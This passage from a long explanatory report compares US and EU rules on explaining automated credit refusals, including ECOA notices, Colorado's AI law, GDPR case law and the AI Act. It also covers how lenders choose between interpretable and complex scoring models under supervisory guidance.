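The scorecard gives 60 points for length of employment, which fewer women than men earn. Under the old test, a woman whose letter cited "length of employment" could have combined it with the bank's approval rates for men and women and challenged the bank to justify the rule. Under the new test, she would have to show that the bank adopted or used the rule in order to disadvantage women, and her letter doesn't explain why the bank chose it.

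This greatly weakens the argument that giving applicants reasons exposes discrimination. A single notice cannot reveal a pattern, and if the CFPB's reading stands, a pattern would not by itself establish a breach of the ECOA. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the lender's own files, such as an email about why it added a factor, than in a notice.

However, a truthful notice can reveal some breaches without any statistics, because section 1002.6 also bans particular uses of information. A lender may not exclude income because it comes from part-time work, consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing, or assume that people in some category will earn less because they are likely to have children. A woman whose refusal letter gives "income from part-time employment" as a reason has good grounds for a complaint.

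Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015, but the Act does not cover the woman applying for a car loan.

### Colorado's additional duties

States can require more than federal law does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers lending and other fields when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. A lender must tell people that it uses such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice.

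A lender that decides against an applicant has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played in it. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She can have incorrect data corrected, but not predictions or scores. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

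Colorado's law does not require the lender to tell a refused applicant which factors counted most against her. The human reviewer, however, must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, as well as the training and authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and may not simply default to the output. A refused borrower therefore still gets the reasons through the ECOA, and Colorado's law gives her a better chance of getting someone to act on them.

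Lenders can combine the federal and Colorado notices in one letter. A federal ECOA notice counts as the Colorado notice only if it contains everything Colorado requires, so an ordinary one will probably need an extra paragraph. The lender may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and a lender will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what the disclosures should contain, so lenders should check the rules before settling on a template.

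### A checklist for judging a notice

Suppose the bank has written two versions of its letter to the borrower, who lost points for a missed payment and her debts. The bank learned about the missed payment from a credit report, but its scorecard does not use a credit bureau's score.

The first letter reads:

> Our advanced decision system considered many factors, and your application did not reach the score we require. Key factors affecting your credit score were recent inquiries and the length of your credit history.

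The second reads:

> We have refused your application for a car loan. The main reasons were a payment you missed in the past year and debts above 40 percent of your income.

The second letter also has a page with the lender's details, the ECOA notice and the FCRA disclosures. The bank would send either letter 12 days after receiving the complete application.

| Question | First letter | Second letter |
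|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive within the time limit? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give reasons, or explain how to request them? | No, only a failed score and factors from a different score | Yes |
| Did the lender actually use the factors it names? | No, neither is in the scorecard | Yes |
| Does it include every principal reason? | No, it omits both | Yes |
| Is each reason specific enough to check or act on? | No, and acting on them would not help her | Yes, she can dispute the missed payment or reduce her debts |
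| Does it include the lender's details and the ECOA notice? | No | Yes |
| If a credit report counted against her, does it make the FCRA disclosures? | No, it does not even name the agency | Yes |
| If Colorado's law applies, does it describe the system's role and her rights to information, correction and review? | No, it mentions a system but none of her rights | No, the bank would have to add this |

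The second letter meets the federal requirements, and the bank told her more than it had to. It could have written only "payment history" and "debts in relation to income".

The borrower can answer most of these questions from her letter, but she would need the scorecard to check whether the bank used the factors it names or left any out. If the bank had used a black-box model and a post-hoc method had picked the wrong factors, the second letter would look just as good to her, so someone inside the bank has to compare the reasons with the model before the letter goes out.

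## Finding what European law requires of lenders and infrastructure operators

A loan applicant's rights in the European Union depend more on how much of the decision was automated than they do in the United States, where a lender must give reasons for a refusal whether or not it used a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers fully automated decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for lenders and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of these do not apply until December 2027.

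### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The woman whose bank refused her a car loan within seconds would therefore be covered if she lived in the EU.

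A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human review, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of automated decisions only in recital 71, not in Article 22. Recitals are not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to explanation existed. The closest binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about her and, if so, request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information when they obtain her data, before there is a decision to explain.

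### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who has to explain a refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not the agency.

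A German court asked whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

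The ruling is easy to apply to a bank that refuses everyone with a score below 500, but harder to apply to one that uses the score as one of a dozen inputs, because the Court did not say how much reliance on the score is enough.

A human reviewer can also take a decision outside Article 22. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that the reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. Many held that a genuine review of each case was then enough, even if the reviewer tended to defer to the machine. Because of automation bias, an applicant could therefore lose her right to an explanation even though the machine still largely determined the result.

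### What the company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment of CK's credit. The agency challenged the order and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her rated her credit as very good, although the assessment behind the refusal apparently found the opposite.

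The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided the agency had already explained enough. CK took the city to court, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

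The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this Article 15(1)(h) required. The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, because without one she could not effectively contest the decision. However complex its system is, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

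The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient for a credit profile. Such an explanation states the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

The words "actually applied" legally require explanations to be faithful, so a plausible reason that had no effect on the refusal is not enough. CK can use her general right of access to check whether the agency's data about her are correct, but she has no comparable way to check its account of the model. The Court required the agency to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal if that result differed from the one it had sent her, but did not give her the expert's list of other scores.

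### Trade secrets as a ground for refusal

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. An Austrian statute supported this argument, since it generally denied people access to information when disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. According to the GDPR's recitals, the applicant should not be refused all information as a result.

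A lender can therefore keep parts of its model secret, but it does not decide which parts. The procedure is slow for someone who wants a car loan, because a dispute will usually reach an authority only after she complains. Counterfactual explanations may help both sides avoid the procedure. Telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with lower debts, for example, reveals one fact about the model but very little about how it combines its inputs.

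### Two answers to one request

Suppose the borrower's bank is in the EU and its scorecard refuses her automatically. She asks for an explanation under Article 15, and the bank drafts two replies. The first reads:

> We assess applications with an algorithm that gives equal weight to personal and financial data. Your result was below the level we require. Further details are a trade secret.

The second reads:

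> Our system refused your application without a member of staff reviewing it. It used your length of employment, your payment record over the past year and your debts as a share of your income. Your six years in your job counted in your favour, but a missed payment and debts above 40 percent of your income counted against you. We would have given you the loan if you had not missed the payment, or if your debts had been no more than 40 percent of your income. The result affects only this application. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your point of view and contest the result.

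The first reply would fail because the borrower cannot tell which data the bank used or how they affected her, and because the bank has decided the trade secret question for itself. Attaching the full formula would not be enough to fix the reply.

The second would very probably meet the requirements of the 2025 judgment. It identifies the data used and shows how different facts would have changed the result, without disclosing any points values. Both counterfactuals are accurate, because either change would have given her a passing score on the scorecard.

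With a more complex model, thousands of changes might have reversed the refusal, and the court did not specify which of them the bank should mention.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act is mostly product safety law. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

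Annex III covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's recitals, a score can determine someone's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and a model can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence decisions. This exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, so it is of little use to lenders.

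The list also includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Their failure could endanger many people at once. The recitals give the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of "safety component". The original definition covered components that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Both parts remain, but a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new provision excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. Such systems still count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety.

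Under the new definition, software that warns of overloads to keep a power line from overheating and starting a fire is a safety component. Software that finds the cheapest mix of power stations is a safety component only if a malfunction could hurt someone. According to the regulation's recitals, the supplier determines the intended purpose, but the test of what happens when the system fails does not depend on the supplier's description. Marketing an overload forecast as an efficiency tool would therefore do little to keep it from counting as a safety component. The change probably excludes fewer control-room systems than it first appears to.

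### What suppliers and users owe

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. A power company that buys forecasting software is normally only a deployer.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What the duty requires |
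|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions on its accuracy, limits and risks |
| Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | People overseeing the system, and people it affects | Competent, trained overseers with authority to act; notice to people when the system helps to decide about them |
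| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not ban black-box models or require an explanation of every output, so a provider can argue that a good manual and reliable test results are enough.

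Article 14 may require more in practice. It names automation bias and requires a design that helps overseers interpret the output correctly. If a grid operator has ten minutes to act and cannot find out which reading an overload forecast is based on, the provider will struggle to show that the operator can interpret the forecast correctly.

Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives an affected person a right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, which is the main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR. The recitals limit it to decisions based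 mainly on the output, although Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use of the output that could substantially influence the result.

If a loan officer genuinely reviews a borrower's score and file before refusing her, the GDPR right to an explanation probably does not apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act could. If the lender refuses her on the score alone, without human review, the GDPR right applies and Article 86 does not, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

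Article 86 adds even less for ordinary consumer loans, which Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit also covers. That directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request an explanation and a human review of the decision whenever automated processing formed part of the credit assessment. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter more for credit outside the directive, such as mortgages.

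### Why a grid customer gets no explanation

Article 86 covers every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. If the grid operator follows a bad forecast and a town loses power, its residents have no right under the AI Act to learn what part the software played. The GDPR usually will not help them either, because the forecast used line temperatures and loads rather than their personal data.

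Wendehorst and Dorffner explain the exclusion by saying that safety components do not really belong in Annex III. Most of the list covers systems used to assess individuals, but an overload forecast is about a power line. A resident has no personal result to contest or entry to correct, so she could do little with an explanation, though the operator and the supervisor can use one to prevent another power cut.

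The reasoning is weaker when software helps choose who loses power. Suppose demand exceeds supply and a safety system recommends disconnecting one district before another. A resident who depends on a ventilator at home might have good reason to ask why her district came first, but the exclusion covers the whole category, including cases like hers.

However, it does not cover everything a utility does. If a power company uses a credit score to refuse a household a supply contract, the company is assessing creditworthiness, and the household has the same rights as any other refused applicant.

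### Whether the delay affects Article 86

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers the same date for Article 86 in its manual on the new right, *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025). The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in the 2026 amendments because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

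The amended Article 113 delays the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's online version of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Going by the text, therefore, the regulation did not postpone Article 86.

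A refused borrower would still have trouble relying on Article 86 today. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. A lender can plausibly argue that none of these systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The borrower can reply, also plausibly, that Article 86 can apply without that rule because it refers directly to the list in Annex III.

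Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers, so a private lender could avoid Article 86 indefinitely by keeping the credit model it uses today and not significantly redesigning it after 2 December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The recital on this exemption is mostly about providers, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly, but the article itself has no such limit.

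Sources differ on the scope of the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, gives December 2027 as the date for the obligations of both providers and deployers of Annex III systems and does not mention Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, likewise describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed. By contrast, *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confines the delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

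The narrower description fits the text better. Even so, Article 111(2) probably means that few if any private lenders owe an Article 86 explanation yet. Borrowers also may not know they could ask for one, because the Article 26 duty to tell them about the system does not apply until December 2027.

### Explanations that comply but do not help

A bank could answer an Article 86 request by writing that its system calculated a score, which a member of staff considered along with the application before refusing it. This would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant would learn nothing she could use. The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". According to an article published by AlgoSoc,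 a Dutch research programme, the right is also likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it.

BEUC would solve the problem by reading Article 86 in the light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful" information according to what the recipient needs to do with it. Article 86 also requires "meaningful" explanations, and its recital says these should give people a basis for exercising their rights. On this reading, the bank's answer breaks the law because the applicant cannot tell from it whether she has anything to contest.

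This is a strong legal argument, but CK's experience shows that it may help little in practice. The city of Vienna accepted the "equal weighting" answer as sufficient. The dispute concerned a contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the judgment that settled what she was owed, and few refused applicants would persist for that long.

BEUC therefore wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked and require them to give reasons promptly when they decline to explain. An applicant who suspected a breach could then complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. These changes would help people who do not know what to ask for.

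BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data and poor validation, but a letter to one applicant is no more likely to do so in Europe than in the United States. Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, is better suited to this because it lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that enforce equality law, obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. But providers do not have to prepare most of that documentation until the postponed duties apply.

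## Choosing a credit model that can meet the duty

Neither US nor European law requires a lender to use a particular kind of model. A lender that owes applicants accurate reasons can choose a model that people can read, or a more complex one whose outputs it explains afterwards. Most lenders do some of both, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, based partly on discussions with large US banks. They limit the model's structure and use post-hoc tools to study the remaining complexity.

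### Scorecards and logistic regression

Lenders usually build a points scorecard from a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of repayment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the applicant, and the b's are the weights that best fit past loans. The odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. The model adds weights on a logarithmic scale, so each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The bank can convert the weights into points.

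Suppose that on the borrower's scorecard 480 points mean repayment odds of 19 to 1, or a 5 percent chance of default, and that every additional 40 points double the odds. Her missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, which halved her odds. Her score of 470 gives odds of about 16 to 1, or a 5.9 percent chance of default. Without the missed payment, her odds would be 32 to 1 and her chance of default 3 percent. The bank can read the reasons for her refusal directly from the points that add up to her score.

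A scorecard gives each input one fixed weight, which often fits badly. In an example from FinRegLab, the risk of default rises gradually with a borrower's debts until they reach some threshold, and then much faster. Developers work around this by splitting inputs into bands, building separate scorecards for different groups of applicants, and adding policy rules. A system with ten scorecards and a page of rules is much harder to follow than a single scorecard.

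Similar inputs also make a model harder to explain. FinRegLab describes developers who have four measures of an applicant's highest card limit and keep two of them, without really knowing what risk each one captures. They usually document the inputs they keep far better than those they leave out.

### Additive models with curved effects

A generalised additive model keeps the addition but replaces each weight with a curve:

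log-odds of repayment = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Using a curve instead of a single weight helps with inputs such as credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using. People who use a moderate share may default less often than people who almost never borrow or who are close to their limits. A curve that rises and then falls can represent this pattern, but a single weight can't because it has to treat higher utilisation as always better or always worse.

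The bank can print one chart per input and read off exactly how much an applicant's value lowered her score. With 20 inputs, a validator can look at every chart in an afternoon.

Curves can also pick up noise. Suppose a handful of past borrowers with 11 years in the same job happened to default. The curve may dip at 11 years, and an applicant with 11 years in her job could score lower than if she had 10 or 12. The letter would give her a true reason that nobody at the bank could defend, so someone has to find the dip and smooth it out.

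A purely additive model also can't capture how one input changes the effect of another. For example, a recent missed payment may indicate much less risk on a card the applicant rarely uses than on a card she uses every week. Developers can add a joint term for a pair of inputs like these, and the model stays readable with a few such terms but not with fifty.

### Boosted trees with restrictions

A decision tree sorts applicants into groups with a series of questions, such as whether they missed a payment and then whether their debts exceed 40 percent of income, and gives each final group a risk estimate. Boosting builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct the errors that remain, and so on. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, can produce thousands of trees, and an applicant's score is the sum of the values the trees assign her.

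Tree-based models can find combinations of factors that nobody specified, but they can also learn patterns that make no sense as reasons for a lending decision. Suppose a bank used to lend to people with two missed payments only if they had large savings, and those people repaid well. If the new model does not include savings, it may learn that a second missed payment lowers the risk. In a letter accurately explaining its decision, the bank could then tell a woman with one missed payment that she would have got the loan with two.

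With a monotonic restriction, the developer of a tree-based credit model specifies that more missed payments must never improve the score if everything else stays the same, and the training program rejects any split that would break this rule. Developers can also limit the number of splits in each tree, which limits how many inputs can combine.

The bank now knows which direction each restricted input pushes the score, so following its advice to avoid missed payments cannot hurt an applicant's score. But it still can't trace a decision through a thousand trees by eye, and will usually need a post-hoc method to find the principal reasons. FinRegLab notes that supporters of heavily restricted models sometimes call them "inherently interpretable", although the mathematics can still be complex enough to need careful validation. A restriction can also be wrong. If the bank required that higher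 credit utilisation never improve the score, the model could not learn that moderate users are safer than people who hardly borrow.

### Unrestricted models with post-hoc explanations

Without these limits, trees can combine as many inputs as the data seem to support. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of calculation, each combining the results of the previous layer. The intermediate numbers may not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

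Adding a post-hoc explanation leaves the model, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but the bank must then validate the explanation method as well as the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, besides sometimes being unfaithful, these explanations can change greatly when the application changes slightly, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. A bank could send two nearly identical applicants different reasons and be unable to establish which letter was right.

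### Large language models

A lender could give a large language model the text of an application and ask for a risk score with reasons. The model would generate its answer a word or so at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text that the lender has probably never seen.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers. A lender can turn off most of this randomness, but it would still not know which facts produced the score. The model's written reasons would read well but might have little to do with how it reached the score.

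FinRegLab reports that US banks do not widely use generative AI (models that produce text or images) for credit decisions, because they doubt they can manage the risks. A less risky use is to have a language model extract figures from payslips and bank statements and pass them to a conventional scoring model. The bank can check the extracted figures against the documents, and the reasons for the credit decision come from the scoring model.

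### How much accuracy interpretability costs

In a 2019 paper, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models. She finds that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as in lending, simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data properly. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and she argues that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

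Her other main argument is against post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and nobody can tell from an applicant's letter whether its explanation is wrong.

In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured on the value of a house, and asked researchers to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. The organisers expected black boxes with explanations attached, but Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model. It sorted the inputs into small groups, scored each group and combined the scores, and it was about as accurate as the best black boxes the team could build. An IBM team won the contest with a short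 set of rules.

This is good evidence that a lender should try an interpretable model first. It is weaker evidence that the lender will lose nothing by using one, because the FICO data had only 23 inputs, which credit experts had designed to be informative. A large lender may have hundreds of rougher inputs and millions of past loans, and such data contains more patterns for complex methods to find.

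More recent comparisons mostly favour machine learning over traditional regression. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* compared models' predictions with the outcomes of accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model using both credit bureau data and cash-flow data (records of money going in and out of bank accounts) predicted best, and one using bureau data alone generally came second. In FinRegLab's simulations at risk levels that mainstream lenders would probably accept, machine learning raised approvals by up to 4 percent, which at 2023 volumes would mean about two million more credit cards and 150,000 more mortgages.

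But those results do not show that a lender needs a black box. Part of the gain came from better data, which a lender can also use in a simple model. Additive models and restricted trees are also machine learning, so a lender may be able to improve on regression without giving up readability. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) use post-hoc explanations of a black box to find the inputs that matter, then train an interpretable model on those inputs alone. On loans from the online platform LendingClub, their ten-input model performed about as well as XGBoost.

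A lender should therefore measure how much accuracy an explainable model loses on its own applicants. The loss may be close to zero, and the lender cannot determine it for a particular portfolio from published averages.

### When auditing a complex model works better

Rudin's argument is strongest when a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, is about what a regulator should do when the simple model is less accurate.

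They imagine a regulator and a lender who want somewhat different things. For example, a lender that profits from late fees may want to approve people who the regulator thinks will end up in trouble. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex model and learn only a limited amount about it. The second option gives the lender some room to pursue its own interests.

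Blattner, Nelson and Spiess show that the simple-model rule is worse if the complex model predicts sufficiently better and the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's. If their aims are very different, full transparency may be worth the lost accuracy.

How the regulator audits the complex model also matters. Standard explanation tools often describe the inputs that matter most on average, so a lender can look fine on that measure while misbehaving in cases where its interests differ from the regulator's. The three economists find that regulators should audit directly for the suspected harm, such as a racial disparity or too many approvals of people who will default. In their tests on consumer lending data, complex models with targeted audits worked better for both the lender and the regulator than simple, fully transparent models.

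This argument seriously challenges a blanket preference for simple models, but it addresses a supervisor's problem rather than an applicant's. A lender owes an applicant the reasons for her own refusal, and an audit of its overall conduct does not supply them. The argument also depends on somebody carrying out the audit. Since the July 2026 change to Regulation B, there is less legal basis in the US for acting on a disparity that an audit finds.

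### Weighing 160 defaults

Suppose the borrower's bank approves 80,000 loans a year. With a restricted model, 4.0 percent of them (3,200) default. With an unrestricted model, the bank would approve the same number, but 3.8 percent (3,040) would default. If each default costs the bank $8,000, the unrestricted model would prevent 160 defaults and save $1.28 million a year. Preventing those defaults also matters for the borrowers, regardless of what the bank saves.

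The bank has to weigh the saving against weaker explanations. Suppose it also refuses 50,000 people a year, and tests suggest that its post-hoc method names a wrong principal reason in 5 percent of letters. The bank would then send 2,500 inaccurate letters a year, each potentially a breach of the ECOA. The saving works out to $512 per inaccurate letter. The bank would also have to pay people to validate the post-hoc method and keep checking it.

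Before making that choice, the lender should check that the saving is real. If it compared the models on a test set of 10,000 loans, the difference would be 20 defaults, and chance alone could easily move the count by that much. The difference may also shrink in a recession, when applicants no longer resemble those in the training data.

The bank should then find out which restriction is causing the loss. FinRegLab describes lenders that require most inputs to push the score in only one direction but allow exceptions where a more complicated relationship is strong and intuitive. Suppose that letting the effect of credit utilisation follow a curve prevents 120 of the 160 defaults. The bank gets $960,000 of the saving by loosening one restriction, a change it can explain to anyone. It then has to weigh only the remaining $320,000 against the inaccurate letters, and the unrestricted model would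 be hard to justify on these figures.

### What bank supervisors expect

US banks also choose models with their examiners in mind. For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. It called for independent validation of a model's design, and for the staff who used the model to question its assumptions when the outputs did not seem to make sense. It did not ban any type of model or mention explainability by name, but a bank could meet these expectations much more easily with a regression than with a neural network.

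Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, under guidance of this kind, banks must check riskier models more thoroughly. Complexity makes a model riskier, so banks most need to understand the models that are hardest to understand. SR 11-7 was formally voluntary, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was in effect a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

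In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued revised guidance, SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It makes complex models somewhat easier to defend, because the agencies accept that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical. Validators can instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

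The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, such as starting a payment, out of SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. It does not prohibit language models, and the agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for them. A bank that wants to score applicants with a language model therefore has less guidance than one using a scorecard. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on how banks manage the risks of AI models.

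Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by the summer the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, without waiting for new guidance, and asking about uses such as lending, but had not required any specific practices.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which contains a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything the government previously called artificial intelligence, rather than in the more familiar sense of machines far more capable than people. The framework covers credit decisions, but according to a footnote it is more relevant to generative and agentic systems, while the principles of SR 26-2 apply to the rest. A bank that uses boosted trees should therefore look first to SR 26-2.

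The OCC tells examiners to judge risk mainly by what could go wrong and how much the system can do without a person, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, a credit model is fairly high-risk, even if it is a simple scorecard, because it affects people's access to money.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one factor in classifying a use of AI. Other factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and the sensitivity of the data. The framework sets no minimum level of explainability and creates no enforceable requirements, but Schroeder's Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes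 that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The week before, the group had called for outside auditors to examine lending models and for a guarantee that lenders would explain any AI decision that went against an applicant.

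This criticism goes too far as a description of the law, because the ECOA already entitles refused applicants to reasons. It is more convincing about supervision. The OCC reminds banks that their legal duties still apply and that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. But since the CFPB withdrew its circulars, no federal document has set out how lenders should check a post-hoc explanation, and the new framework could have done so.

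Better Markets also objected that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The objection seems fair, because the framework tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk (how much of it they will accept), but Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance section says boards might set one.

### Waivers for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, propose a more explicit trade-off between performance and explainability. A supervisor could first ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms a simpler one in various scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better but falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could waive part of the standard.

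The waiver would come with conditions. The bank might have to test the model's stability often, let outsiders test it, keep it under human oversight, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it in extreme situations. The bank would have to be ready to stop using any model with serious effects on customers as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

This approach fits the analysis by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess quite well, and it requires the lender to prove the gain in accuracy that Rudin doubts. But it works only for rules that supervisors control. A US supervisor could relax its expectations about validation but could not excuse a bank from telling a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.

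### Which models lenders use

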